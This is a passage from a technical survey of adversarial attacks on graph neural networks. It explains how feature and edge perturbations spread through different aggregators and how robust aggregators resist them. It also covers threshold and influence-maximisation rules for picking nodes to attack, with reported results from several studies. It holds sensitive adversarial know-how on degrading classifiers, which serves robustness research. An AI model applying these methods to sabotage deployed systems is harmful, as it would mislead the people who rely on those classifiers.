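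The GCN's weights fall as the degree of either node rises. A leaf in the star gives the hub's message a weight of 0.22, compared with 0.5 under the mean, so a faulty hub does about half as much damage in total. The hub gives each leaf's message a weight of 0.22 instead of 0.1. A change therefore passes most strongly between two nodes that both have few neighbours. Finkelshtein and colleagues used this to choose an attacking node when they had no access to the model. They picked the target's neighbour with the fewest neighbours of its own.

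Aggregators also differ in how they respond to a new edge. If all of a node's neighbours send 1 and a new neighbour also sends 1, the sum rises but the mean and the maximum stay the same.

### Maximum and minimum

Naman and colleagues describe three things that can happen under maximum aggregation when node C sends a new value to node A:

- C's value falls from 4 to 2 while another neighbour sends 5. A's result was 5 and stays 5.
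- C's value, the largest so far, rises from 6 to 8. A's result rises by the full 2.
- C's value falls from 6 to 4, and the next largest value is 5. A's result falls only to 5, so half of the change passes.

Max aggregation takes the maximum of each coordinate separately, so a changed message can alter some coordinates of the merged vector and not others. The merged vector stays the same only if none of these maximums change.

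If a node's merged vector and its own representation are both unchanged, it computes the same new representation and sends its neighbours the same messages, so the spread can stop there. Nodes further along that route can then change only if the perturbation reaches them another way. With mean aggregation, an altered message almost always changes the result, even if only slightly, unless several changes cancel out.

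In their 2023 work on InkStream, Wu and colleagues measured how often changes stop in this way. They made 100 edge changes in each of two graphs, a version of Cora with 19,793 papers and a graph of about 717,000 nodes from the review site Yelp. On average, only about 3% of the nodes within reach changed at all.

Wu and colleagues modified standard networks, using the minimum as the aggregator in a two-layer GCN and a two-layer GraphSAGE, and the maximum instead of the usual sum in a five-layer GIN. In GraphSAGE and GIN, each node also combines the aggregator's output with its own previous representation. A change at the node therefore bypasses the aggregator, and a node that changes in one layer will usually change again in the next. Wu and colleagues note that this makes nodes in these two networks easier to affect.

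The 3% figure may be too low for a false feature, which starts spreading through all of a node's neighbours at once and so has more chances to get through than an edge change. The figure also counts changed nodes without measuring how much each one changed.

The size of a change matters with max aggregation because the largest value passes through undiluted. Mean aggregation would reduce a neighbour's false value to about 1/21,700 of its size at the largest hub in the Reddit graph. With max aggregation, a value larger than all the others becomes the hub's result, and the hub can pass it on to every neighbour in the next layer. Small accidental errors are therefore likely to disappear, but an attacker who can send extreme values can get them to many nodes undiluted.

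### Attention

In a graph attention network, a node can affect its own weight. The weight that node v gives to node u is

$$\alpha_{vu} = \frac{\exp(z_{vu})}{\sum_j \exp(z_{vj})}, \qquad z_{vu} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\left(a \cdot [W h_v \,\|\, W h_u]\right)$$

where the sum runs over the nodes from which v receives messages. The vector a and the matrix W are learned, and the bars join two vectors end to end. LeakyReLU is a ReLU that reduces negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. Changing u's representation alters both its message and its score z_vu. Because the weights add up to 1, any weight that u gains comes from the other neighbours.

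Suppose five messages have equal scores, so each has a weight of 20%. If a perturbation raises one message's score by 2, its weight rises to 65%, and if it raises the score by 4, the weight rises to 93%. Lowering the score by 2 instead lowers the weight to 3%. Mean aggregation would keep the weight at 20% in every case.

For a small change, the two effects add up. Leaving out the multiplication by W, and writing m_v for the weighted average and g for the gradient of the score with respect to u's representation, the derivative is

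$$\frac{\partial m_v}{\partial h_u} = \alpha_{vu}\left(I + (h_u - m_v)\,g^{\top}\right)$$

The first term is the change that an average with fixed weights would pass on. The second comes from the shift in weights, and it grows with the difference between u's representation and the average. A node whose representation is already far from the average can therefore have much more effect than its weight alone would produce.

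Attention can also protect a node. If the network has learned to give low scores to a certain kind of message, an accidental error that produces such a message also lowers the message's weight. An attacker with access to the network's gradients will instead look for changes that raise the score.

### The breakdown point

Statisticians measure an average's resistance to false values by its breakdown point, the smallest share of inputs that someone must replace to move the result arbitrarily far. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) defines it for an aggregator μ with n inputs X as

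$$\epsilon^*(\mu, X) = \min_{1 \le m \le n}\left\{\frac{m}{n} : \sup_{\tilde{X}_m} \lVert \mu(X) - \mu(\tilde{X}_m) \rVert = \infty\right\}$$

where X̃_m is X with m of its inputs replaced. For the mean, the sum and the maximum, one false input is enough, so the breakdown point is 1/n. For the median, it is ⌊(n+1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets mean rounding down. With five messages, an attacker must control three.

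The measure is about extreme values, and smaller attacks can still have an effect. In the opening example, one false message doubled the median from 3 to 6.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) argue in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* that attacks on edges succeed because the GCN's weighted average has a low breakdown point. They trained a two-layer GCN and tried every possible change to a single edge at each node. Adding one edge could flip the prediction for 79.6% of the nodes in Cora and 84.7% in CiteSeer, while deleting one could do so for only 14.3% and 13.8%. A new edge can bring in a message unlike any the node already receives, whereas a deletion only removes an existing message.

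They then replaced the weighted average with a median or a trimmed mean. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. Theirs discards 45% at each end, rounded down to a whole number of values. For ten or fewer messages, this equals the median, which probably explains why the two methods scored almost the same.

To test the aggregators, Chen and colleagues changed one to five edges per target, using the attack that Zügner and colleagues published in 2018. They calculated a score by multiplying the accuracy at each number of changes by that number, then adding the results. Dividing this score by 15, the highest possible, gives an average accuracy that puts more weight on larger attacks.

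| Dataset | GCN, edges at the target | Median, edges at the target | GCN, edges elsewhere | Median, edges elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 14% | 31% | 63% | 77% |
| CiteSeer | 13% | 24% | 52% | 63% |
| PubMed | 8% | 25% | 61% | 79% |

In the last two columns, which test whether a change spreads, the median recovered 11 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, and it lost none on the unaltered graphs. A network can also get this improvement without an aggregator that has a high breakdown point. SimPGCN, which also takes into account how similar nodes' features are, matched the median on CiteSeer and beat it on PubMed when the changed edges were elsewhere.

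These results may also overstate the median's robustness. The attack chooses its changes using a simplified GCN, so it targets weaknesses of a weighted average. An attack designed for the median might do more damage.

### The Soft Medoid

The medoid of a set of vectors is the member with the smallest total distance to the others. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann turned it into an aggregator in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020). A network can't easily learn through an abrupt choice of one vector, so their Soft Medoid takes a weighted average in which central vectors count for more:

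$$\mu(X) = \sum_i s_i x_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_j \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert\right)}{\sum_k \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_j \lVert x_k - x_j \rVert\right)}$$

T sets how strongly the average favours the centre. The result approaches the medoid as T approaches zero and is close to the mean when T is very large. The breakdown point is 0.5, the highest possible.

The Soft Median, defined in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, limits the effect of an outlier by giving each message a weight that falls exponentially with its distance from the median. Suppose four of five messages are 0, the fifth is x, and the temperature T is 1. If x is 1, the result is about 0.012, while the mean would be 0.2. If x is 10, the result is practically zero, because the weight shrinks much faster than the value grows. The result moves the most, by 0.028, when x is about 0.4. The Soft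 Median has the same breakdown point as the ordinary median.

Neither the median nor the Soft Medoid protects a node whose only neighbour is perturbed. The node aggregates two messages, its own and the neighbour's. The median of two values is their mean, and the Soft Medoid also weights the two messages equally because each is equally far from the other, so half of any change gets through. A false message that arrives through a new edge is easier to resist, because it is one of three.

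Many nodes in citation networks have few neighbours. The best results in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* came from models that first added edges to the graph by simulating diffusion over it. The extra neighbours make it easier to outweigh a false message, but the added edges also turn nodes that were several hops apart into direct neighbours.

### Six networks and one perturbed node

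In 2022, Finkelshtein and colleagues tested how several kinds of network respond when a single node's features change. For each target node, they picked a random node within reach and searched for a harmful change to its words. In a second version, the perturbed node could not be a neighbour of the target. The table shows accuracy on the original graph and the percentage points lost in each version.

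| Network | Cora, original accuracy | Lost, any node | Lost, non-neighbour | CiteSeer, original accuracy | Lost, any node | Lost, non-neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 80.5% | 9.0 | 4.0 | 68.5% | 20.8 | 7.3 |
| GraphSAGE | 78.7% | 8.0 | 2.4 | 66.0% | 21.3 | 5.8 |
| Attention network | 78.2% | 10.3 | 5.8 | 65.6% | 20.2 | 10.9 |
| GIN (sum) | 57.7% | 42.8 | 15.6 | 39.5% | 24.6 | 20.6 |
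| Soft Medoid GCN | 78.8% | 30.0 | 26.4 | 68.2% | 46.1 | 38.9 |
| Robustly trained GCN | 79.7% | 5.3 | 0.3 | 58.0% | 13.5 | 1.2 |

The Soft Medoid network was meant to improve on the plain GCN but did much worse. On Cora, perturbing one node cut its accuracy from 78.8% to 48.8%, and perturbing a non-neighbour cut it to 52.4%.

One likely reason is that the perturbation was a different kind. Geisler and colleagues designed the Soft Medoid to resist false edges, and they report that it made their networks less robust to changed features. An attack that changes only a few words in a node's features may not produce an extreme message, so the message can keep much of its weight. The Soft Medoid can even amplify a small change. If T is low and the perturbed neighbour is the most central one, that neighbour gets nearly all the weight, so the change passes on almost whole instead of at a fifth of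 its size.

Edges added by the diffusion step could be another reason. Finkelshtein and colleagues used the published code but do not report whether their model included this step, and the original paper uses the name "SM GCN" for versions with and without it. In the plain GCN on Cora, a non-neighbour did less than half as much damage as a node chosen from all those within reach. In the Soft Medoid network it did 88% as much, as one would expect if the added edges had turned many "non-neighbours" into neighbours. This evidence is indirect, and running the test with and without the added edges would settle the question.

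The robustly trained GCN lost the least accuracy. It uses the same aggregator as the plain GCN but learns its weights with Zügner and Günnemann's 2019 method, which trains the network to withstand the worst permitted changes to node features. On Cora, its accuracy fell from 79.7% to 74.4%, and perturbing a non-neighbour had almost no effect. On CiteSeer, it was about 10 points less accurate than the plain GCN before the attack and 3 points less accurate after it. Finkelshtein and colleagues conclude that robust networks are as vulnerable as a standard GCN. That conclusion fits the results for the Soft Medoid but understates the benefit of robust training, at least on Cora.

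On PubMed, GIN lost 18.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the attention network, 4.2 for the GCN and 3.7 for GraphSAGE. Its loss of 42.8 points on Cora is probably an error, since it lost only 25.2 when two nodes were perturbed. GIN's losses are consistent with a sum passing on changes undiluted, but GIN was also much less accurate than the others to begin with, so many of its correct predictions may have had small margins.

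The ranking changed when the attack could alter each feature by more. Finkelshtein and colleagues raised this limit in steps to 0.3 on PubMed, where the average nonzero feature is about 0.04. The attention network's accuracy fell sharply, while the other three networks lost less. They did not test why, but the exponential in the attention weights is a plausible cause. A larger change in features can produce a larger rise in the perturbed node's attention score. The node then sends a false message that also gets more weight, leaving less for the messages from other nodes.

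### When edge weights are an input

A mean aggregator limits a change only if the network computes the weights itself. Many implementations multiply the features by whatever adjacency matrix they receive, even for models such as GIN that are supposed to sum neighbours without weights. An entry of 5 in the matrix multiplies that neighbour's message by 5.

The injection attack in *PEANUT* adds new nodes whose features are all zero. In the first layer, these nodes add nothing to the messages their neighbors receive, but they collect messages from those neighbors. In the second layer, they send this mixture back out, so nodes in distant parts of the graph affect each other. The attacker looks at the network's outputs once and uses them to choose edge weights that should move the outputs as far as possible.

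The main test used a two-layer GCN without activation functions, which was 86.9% accurate on Cora. Injecting 27 nodes, 1% of the graph, lowered accuracy by less than 1 percentage point, but injecting 135 lowered it by 41.6 points. Accuracy still fell by 33.3 points when the 135 nodes had random edge weights, so most of the damage came simply from allowing arbitrary weights.

In these tests, the network still adjusted the weights for node degree after the attack. When the attacker could alter the matrix after that adjustment, two injected nodes cut accuracy by 59.2 points, to 27.7%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell to an average of 6.2% across the seven classes. A network that put every paper in a single class containing 27.7% of the papers would get the same two scores.

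*PEANUT* recommends checking the matrix before using it. For a citation network, a program can reject any entry other than 0 or 1 and calculate the degree adjustment itself. The check is harder in traffic forecasting, where other values can be legitimate edge weights.

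## When an arriving change flips a prediction

A change can move a node's logits without altering its predicted class. Suppose a node has logits of 2.0, 1.2 and −0.5, and a false feature at another node lowers the first by 0.3 and raises the second by 0.3. The margin shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2, and the probability of the predicted class falls from 65% to 52%, but the class stays the same. Predictions therefore flip only at affected nodes, and usually at only some of them.

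*The Confidence Trap* (2026) describes attacks that change edges to distort a network's confidence while leaving its predicted classes the same, so checking only the classes would not reveal the damage. The attacks estimate how far changing each candidate edge would move the gap between the two highest class probabilities, and they avoid edges that would probably close it.

### The threshold rule

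Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, derived a rule for when a prediction flips. They took an L-layer GCN with mean aggregation and added the same vector ε to the features of every node in a set S. They also kept the assumption of the random-walk theorem that every path through the network is open with the same probability ρ. Averaged over open and closed paths, the logits are then a linear function of the features, and those of a target v become

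$$\bar h_v(S) = \bar h_v(\varnothing) + W\varepsilon \sum_{u \in S} (M^L)_{vu}$$

Here h̄_v(∅) is the list of v's expected logits before the change. W is ρ times the product of the learned weight matrices, with one row per class and one column per feature. Wε is how far each class's logit would move if the full perturbation reached v, and the sum of walk weights is the fraction that reaches it.

Let y be the correct class, which the network predicts at first, and k any other class. Class k overtakes y when its logit becomes the larger of the two. Writing w_k for row k of W and rearranging gives

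$$\sum_{u \in S} (M^L)_{vu} \;>\; \theta_v = \frac{\bar h_{v,y}(\varnothing) - \bar h_{v,k}(\varnothing)}{(w_k - w_y)\cdot\varepsilon}$$

The numerator is v's margin over class k. The denominator, which we call the push, measures how strongly the perturbation favours k over y. If the push is zero or negative, this perturbation cannot change the prediction to k, however large it is.

With more than two classes, the threshold is the smallest ratio among the classes with a positive push, and the winning class need not be the original runner-up. In the example with logits of 2.0, 1.2 and −0.5, suppose the push is 1 towards the second class and 5 towards the third. The ratios are 0.8/1 = 0.8 and 2.5/5 = 0.5, so the third class overtakes the original prediction before the second does.

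### One perturbed leaf

In the star with one hub and nine leaves, a change at one leaf has a two-layer walk weight of 0.30 at that leaf, 0.06 at the hub and 0.05 at each other leaf. A change at the hub has a weight of 0.46 at the hub and 0.30 at each leaf. Suppose every node has a margin of 0.4 and the perturbation affects every node's margin equally per unit of weight.

| Push | Threshold | Flips after a change at one leaf | Flips after a change at the hub |
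|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | None | The hub |
| 4 | 0.1 | The perturbed leaf | All ten nodes |
| 7 | 0.057 | The perturbed leaf and the hub | All ten nodes |
| 10 | 0.04 | All ten nodes | All ten nodes |

The affected set has ten nodes in every row of the table. With a push of 4, a change at the hub causes about four times as much total movement as a change at a leaf, but ten times as many flips. When the change is at a leaf, raising the push from 7 to 10 enlarges the change at every node by 43% and increases the number of flips from two to ten. Small differences in the push can therefore greatly change the number of flips when many nodes have similar thresholds.

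### Distance against margin

Under this rule, a distant node with a small margin can flip even when closer nodes keep their predictions. On the long path with five layers and mean aggregation, a neighbour receives 0.19 of a change and a node three hops away receives 0.06. A push of 10 therefore shrinks the neighbour's margin by about 1.9 and the distant node's by about 0.6. If the neighbour has a margin of 2.5 and the distant node has a margin of 0.5, only the distant node flips.

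Attackers with a limited budget can lower accuracy further by targeting nodes with small margins. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* notes that attacks on a whole graph commonly try to raise the average loss, and that with small budgets they direct much of their effort at nodes the network already misclassifies. An alternative objective concentrates on nodes with margins near zero. When each attack could change 10% of the edges in Cora-ML, a GCN's accuracy was 72.0% under the usual objective and 66.2% under the alternative.

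Whether a prediction flips depends on more than its margin. Kumar and Mishra (2026), in *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation*, arrived at a rule of the same form for models trained to work on many different graphs. To a first approximation, the smallest perturbation that flips a node's prediction is the node's margin divided by its gain, which here means how far the node moves towards the decision boundary per unit of perturbation.

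Kumar and Mishra tested six such models. They summarised each model's margins by its accuracy above chance, which had almost no relation to the success of attacks through real inputs across 21 combinations of model and dataset (a rank correlation of 0.01). The gain ranked outcomes better, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.87 among attacks of the same type. However, they measured the gain from the first part of the same attack curves, so some correlation is to be expected, and overall accuracy is a poor guide to the margins of individual nodes. Their estimate from unattacked data, which uses both margin and sensitivity, had a correlation of 0.65 with the perturbation size at which models collapsed, which is moderate support for the combined rule from only 11 cases.

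### Why a flip does not start a cascade

The threshold rule resembles the linear threshold model, a much older model of how products and ideas spread among people. *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) describes a version in which a person adopts a product once the combined weight of the neighbours who have adopted it reaches that person's threshold. New adopters count towards their neighbours' thresholds in the next step, so a few early adopters can start a cascade. Influence maximisation is the problem of choosing a fixed number of starting people to maximise the expected number of final adopters.

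Ma and colleagues showed that choosing which nodes to perturb is a special case without the cascade. In their version, each node has two copies, a possible source and a target. Influence runs only from sources to targets, and a target that flips does not become a source.

In the star with a push of 7, a change at one leaf flips that leaf and the hub, but the other eight leaves keep their classes. If the flipped hub counted as a new source, it would add 0.30 at every leaf, far above the threshold of 0.057, and all ten predictions would flip. The flip itself does not spread, because each label is an output that no other node receives during the same forward pass. The hub's altered representation does reach the leaves, but their walk weight of 0.05 already includes it.

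A cascade, in which one flipped prediction causes others, needs some process outside the forward pass. For example, if a platform closes every account that its network classifies as invalid, one false classification removes a node and its edges, which changes the graph for the next run. Training a new model on the old model's predicted labels could also pass on errors.

### Several perturbed nodes

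When several nodes change, their walk weights at each target add up. With fixed thresholds, each additional changed node can cause more new errors than the last, even though the easiest targets flip first. In the star with a push of 4, perturbing one leaf flips one prediction. Perturbing a second leaf brings the hub's total to 0.12, above the threshold of 0.1, so both that leaf and the hub flip. The remaining leaves have exactly 0.10, so they don't flip. Perturbing a third leaf raises them to 0.15 and flips the last seven predictions, so perturbing more leaves adds no flips.

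A function has diminishing returns, or is submodular, if adding an item to a set never gains less than adding it to a larger set that contains the first:

$$f(S \cup \{u\}) - f(S) \;\ge\; f(T \cup \{u\}) - f(T) \qquad \text{whenever } S \subseteq T$$

An attacker without access to the model does not know the thresholds, and Ma and colleagues treated them as random. The expected number of errors is then

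$$\sum_v F_v\Big(\sum_{u \in S} (M^L)_{vu}\Big)$$

where F_v(x) is the probability that v's threshold is below x. They proved that this sum is submodular if each F_v rises more and more slowly above zero, or in other words if larger positive thresholds are never more likely than smaller ones.

To check this condition, they trained 1,000 GCNs on Cora from different starting weights and estimated the thresholds of individual papers. In the published histograms for 18 randomly selected papers, larger positive thresholds were mostly less common. The estimates themselves rely on the equal-probability assumption, so this checks only the shape of the distribution, not the rule.

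Finding the best set of nodes is NP-hard even without a cascade, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. But if the function never decreases and has diminishing returns (is submodular), a greedy method that repeatedly adds the node with the largest gain always reaches at least 63% of the best possible value. Kempe and colleagues applied this result to cascades with random thresholds. They also showed that when every node has a known, fixed threshold such as 1/2, no efficient method can guarantee a useful fraction of the best value unless P = NP.

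When perturbations are strong, diminishing returns have a simpler explanation. Ma and colleagues (2020) considered the case where one well-chosen node is enough to flip any target that can flip at all. Each perturbed node then flips a certain set of predictions, and the total number of errors is the number of predictions in these sets, counting each prediction once. If two perturbed nodes flip ten predictions each and share six, together they flip 14.

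In that study, choosing nodes by column sum kept raising the loss after accuracy had stopped falling. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* suggests that the perturbed nodes had already flipped every prediction within reach. Later results fit this fairly well. On CiteSeer, column-sum selection lowered a GCN's accuracy by 5.2 percentage points in the 2020 test and by only 5.5 in 2021, when the perturbation was ten times as strong.

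### Choosing nodes across a whole graph

Three studies tested how much an attacker could lower a model's accuracy by changing the features of a few well-chosen nodes, without seeing the model's weights or predictions. In their main tests, all three excluded the 10% of nodes with the most connections, because an attacker is unlikely to control a highly connected node such as a celebrity's account.

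In 2020 and 2021, Ma and colleagues perturbed 1% of the nodes (27 papers in Cora, 33 in CiteSeer and 197 in PubMed). They changed the 2% of features that mattered most to the classification, adding or subtracting a fixed amount, called the strength, which was 1 in 2020 and 10 in 2021. To pick these features and decide whether to add or subtract, the 2020 test used gradients from the model under attack, while the 2021 test used 20 separately trained GCNs.

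The 2021 method selects nodes greedily under assumed threshold distributions. In the version used for the table below, positive thresholds are distributed uniformly up to 0.01. Once the selected nodes account for 1% of a target's four-step walk weight, that target can't raise the score further, so the method favors nodes that add weight to targets still below 1%. On a small artificial graph with four communities, it spread its selections more evenly across the communities than the weaker methods did.

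In *GAIM*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) designed a separate perturbation for each node. They trained a substitute network without activation functions, so its logits are exactly linear in the features. For each candidate node and each target within reach, they calculated which permitted feature changes would do most to raise another class's logit above that of the predicted class. They scored each candidate by the largest number of targets it could flip to the same class, and built its perturbation from the most common of these changes. They then selected the nodes with the highest scores. Once a target had counted for one candidate, it did not count for another.

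They used the same three citation networks, with a slightly smaller version of Cora, and added two larger graphs, Flickr (a network of online images with 89,250 nodes) and a version of the Reddit graph. They perturbed 0.1% of the nodes in each of the larger graphs, which was 89 nodes in Flickr and 233 in Reddit.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a two-layer GCN lost. Its original accuracy was 85–86% on Cora and PubMed, 75% on CiteSeer, 52% on Flickr and 94% on Reddit.

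| Dataset | 2020, random nodes | 2020, chosen nodes | 2021, random nodes | 2021, chosen nodes | GAIM test, random nodes | GAIM, chosen nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 4.3 | 7.1 | 7.9 | 16.7 | 3.7 | 18.7 |
| CiteSeer | 3.8 | 10.0 | 5.3 | 14.3 | 4.0 | 17.8 |
| PubMed | 3.7 | 8.4 | 6.6 | 16.2 | 3.7 | 23.9 |
| Flickr | – | – | – | – | 3.9 | 7.4 |
| Reddit | – | – | – | – | 0.3 | 21.0 |

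Dividing the accuracy lost by the share of nodes perturbed gives the number of extra errors per perturbed node, if the rest of the graph behaves like the test set. For randomly selected nodes on Cora in 2021, this is about 8, half the rough estimate of 16 papers in a two-layer affected set. For GAIM, it is 24 on PubMed and 210 on Reddit. These figures are net, so a prediction that flips from one wrong class to another doesn't count, and one that flips to the correct class offsets an error.

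Other networks lost more accuracy than the GCN. In the 2021 test on Cora, a two-layer attention network fell from 87.7% to 55.9%, nearly twice the GCN's loss. In the 2020 test, Ma and colleagues also attacked a seven-layer jumping knowledge network, which fell from 86.2% to 52.7% on Cora after changes to the same number of papers. When the papers were chosen at random, it lost 17.4 points, four times as much as the GCN. The extra layers let a change reach far more predictions, although the two networks also differ in design.

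Some of these perturbations are unrealistic. Cora's word features are binary, so adding 10 to one does not correspond to any change in the paper's text. Yang and colleagues kept every feature within limits, but on Flickr and Reddit the limits were the smallest and largest values of any feature in the dataset, so a feature could still change by a very large amount. On Reddit, perturbing 233 random nodes this way cut an attention network's accuracy from 93.4% to an average of 44.5%, with wide variation between trials.

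GAIM's advantage over the earlier methods is uncertain. In Yang and colleagues' reruns on a GCN, the earlier methods did no better than random selection on Cora and PubMed, although the 2021 paper reports that they clearly beat it on both. Differences in the perturbations might explain the discrepancy, but this can't be confirmed from the papers. On the attention network for Cora, the rerun 2021 method did more damage than GAIM, reducing accuracy to 52.7%, compared with 61.2% for GAIM.

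Yang and colleagues also tested GAIM with one shared perturbation instead of a separate one for each node. This lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora to 77.7%, while the full method lowered it to 67.4%, so about half of the damage depended on tailoring the features to each node. In the threshold rule, selecting nodes increases the walk weights at the targets, and tailoring the features increases the push.

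Their results for larger attacks also show diminishing returns. Perturbing 1% of the nodes lowered the GCN's average accuracy on the three citation networks from 82% to 62%. Perturbing five times as many nodes lowered it to 24.5%, a drop just under three times as large.

### Where the assumptions fail

The threshold rule treats the network as linear, but large perturbations open and close gates, which breaks that assumption. Under the rule, making a perturbation ten times stronger divides every positive threshold by ten, and a target that has flipped to a wrong class can never return to the correct one as the perturbation grows. In a real network, a stronger perturbation may close the path that carried it, and the prediction may flip back. The rule is exact for a network without activation functions once the weights are known.

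Even a very strong perturbation leaves many predictions unchanged. The 2021 method lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora by 7.6 points at a strength of 1 and by 16.7 points at a strength of 10, although the two tests also built their perturbations differently. Nodes more than two hops from every perturbed node cannot flip at any strength. According to the rule, a node that the shared vector pushes further into its correct class cannot flip either.

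The rule also requires fixed walk weights. In an attention network the weights change with the features, and with a maximum aggregator the contributions from several nodes do not sum. The node choices still transferred well to attention networks, so a rough idea of which nodes reach many others seems to be enough for an effective attack, although predicting exactly which targets flip is harder.

The greedy guarantee applies to the expected number of errors under the assumed thresholds, so a particular trained network can behave differently. Ma and colleagues point out that neighbouring nodes tend to have related predictions, so their thresholds are not independent and the actual number of errors may be far from the average. They also gave every node the same threshold distribution, but a paper surrounded by others of its class probably has a larger margin than one on the border between two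 subjects.

All three studies measured accuracy over whole test sets. Their results show that the rule is useful for choosing nodes to attack. A direct test of the rule would be to calculate each target's threshold in a trained network, perturb one node, and compare the predicted flips with the actual ones.

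## Measured damage by distance in node classification

The attacks on whole graphs measure how many predictions a few perturbed nodes can flip. Other experiments perturb a node at some distance from a single target, record whether the target's prediction flips, and restore the original graph before attacking the next target. If accuracy falls to 76% in such a test, 24% of the targets were misclassified, each after a separate perturbation.

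### The target and the nodes around it

Zügner and colleagues made the first comparison of this kind in 2018. Their attack, Nettack, changes words and edges either at the target or at nodes near it. They tested it on Cora-ML, CiteSeer and PolBlogs, a network of 1,222 political blogs. In each of five random splits of the data, they attacked 40 targets that a simplified GCN had classified correctly. They chose the ten with the largest margins, the ten with the smallest, and 20 others at random.

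Nettack could make two more changes than the target had neighbours, or six for a paper with four neighbours. Each change added or removed one word or one edge. Zügner and colleagues then retrained a GCN on the altered graph. The table shows the share of targets it still classified correctly.

| Change | Cora-ML | CiteSeer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Nettack, at five nodes near the target | 67% | 62% | 86% |
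| Random new edges at the target | 61% | 60% | 36% |
| Nettack, at the target | 1% | 2% | 6% |

Almost no predictions stayed correct after an attack on the target itself, but in the citation networks about two thirds did after an attack through nearby nodes. Even random edges between the target and nodes of other classes did slightly more damage than carefully chosen changes nearby. In PolBlogs, where the average degree is about 27, the attack through nearby nodes lowered the share of correct predictions by only 7 percentage points. The five nodes used in the attack are a small part of most neighbourhoods in that graph, so the other neighbours may have diluted the change.

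These results give only a rough idea of the effect of distance. Zügner and colleagues picked the five nodes at random from the target's neighbourhood, and since many papers have fewer than five neighbours, some of them may have been more than one hop away. The attack also worked with fixed weights, but the shares in the table are all for retrained networks, where the changes could also act through the learned weights.

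Much of Nettack's strength comes from changing edges. On the simplified GCN, Zügner and colleagues found that edge changes moved the target's prediction further than feature changes did, and that combining the two worked best. Attacks on features alone have since improved. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) presents one that needs no gradients and outperformed Nettack in all 20 of the paper's comparisons on individual targets in Cora and CiteSeer.

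### One perturbed node at different distances

Finkelshtein and colleagues isolated the spread of a feature change by changing the features of one node while keeping the graph's edges and the learned weights of a two-layer GCN fixed. The table shows the accuracy on the test nodes for each choice of perturbed node.

| Perturbed node | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 68.5% | 78.5% | 89.1% |
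| Random non-neighbour within reach | 76.5% | 61.2% | 75.5% | 87.8% |
| Random node within reach | 71.5% | 47.7% | 74.3% | 85.5% |
| Neighbour with the fewest links | 61.2% | 34.5% | 66.0% | 55.8% |
| The target itself | 53.4% | 23.4% | 46.3% | 80.1% |

In a two-layer network, a non-neighbour that can affect the target is exactly two hops away. Perturbing one lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 7.3 percentage points, which is 9% to 16% of the drop from perturbing the target itself. On Cora, accuracy fell by 4.0 points, so about one in twenty correct predictions became wrong.

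Changing a random node within reach lowered accuracy by an average of 9.4 points over the four graphs, and changing a random non-neighbour lowered it by 3.9. Finkelshtein and colleagues report averages of 11 and 5 points, which match the averages for the three citation networks alone.

The row for a random node within reach mixes neighbours with nodes two hops away, in proportions that differ between graphs. In the Twitter graph, an average account has about 46 neighbours and, by the rough estimate from degree and depth, about 2,000 other accounts within two hops. A random choice would pick a neighbour only about 2% of the time, so the result gives little information about the effect of changing a neighbour. The Twitter test set also has only 249 accounts, so a loss of 1.3 points is about three accounts.

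The damage was greatest on CiteSeer in every row except the second-to-last, where it was about as great on Twitter. CiteSeer's papers have the fewest neighbours on average, so each message has more weight, and the attack could change up to 37 words in CiteSeer, compared with 14 in Cora. The experiment does not separate these two causes.

The budget for PubMed and Twitter is uncertain because an appendix and the main text give different limits. The appendix allows changes to 5% of the features in PubMed, by up to 0.04 each, and to 10% in Twitter, by up to 0.01 each. The main text gives a limit of 0.1 for both. Comparisons within a column are fair if the limit was the same throughout, but comparisons between graphs are less reliable.

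Finkelshtein and colleagues also trained eight-layer networks on the citation graphs and varied the distance from one to eight hops. The damage shrank with distance until about four hops, then levelled off. They suggest that two layers are enough for these tasks, and that the extra layers therefore learn to pass on little of what they receive.

The walk weights offer another explanation. On a long path with eight layers of mean aggregation, 15% of a change reaches a node one hop away, 4% a node four hops away, and 0.015% a node eight hops away. If 4% is already too little to flip most predictions, moving the perturbed node further away makes no visible difference.

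The damage grew almost in proportion to the number of perturbed nodes. On PubMed, perturbing one random node within reach lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, two by 8.6 and five by 18.8. This is roughly what one would expect if the nodes' walk weights at the target add up and margins vary widely between targets.

### Why the neighbour with the fewest links does more harm

An attacker who can choose the perturbed node does far more damage than one who controls a random node. Part of the extra damage comes from distance, because the node with the fewest links is always a neighbour of the target. The rest comes from the GCN's weights, which in both layers give more influence to neighbours with few links.

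Suppose the target has three neighbours, none of them connected to each other. One neighbour links only to the target, and another has nine links in total. A change at either of these two can reach the target by two walks. It can stay at the neighbour in the first layer and move to the target in the second, or move to the target in the first layer and stay there in the second.

| | Neighbour with 1 link | Neighbour with 9 links |
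|---|---|---|
| Weight of the edge to the target | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Weight the neighbour gives itself | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Weight the target gives itself | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total over both walks | 0.27 | 0.06 |

The neighbour with one link sends the target almost five times as much of the change, because its message has more weight there and its representation has mixed with fewer others before it sends that message.

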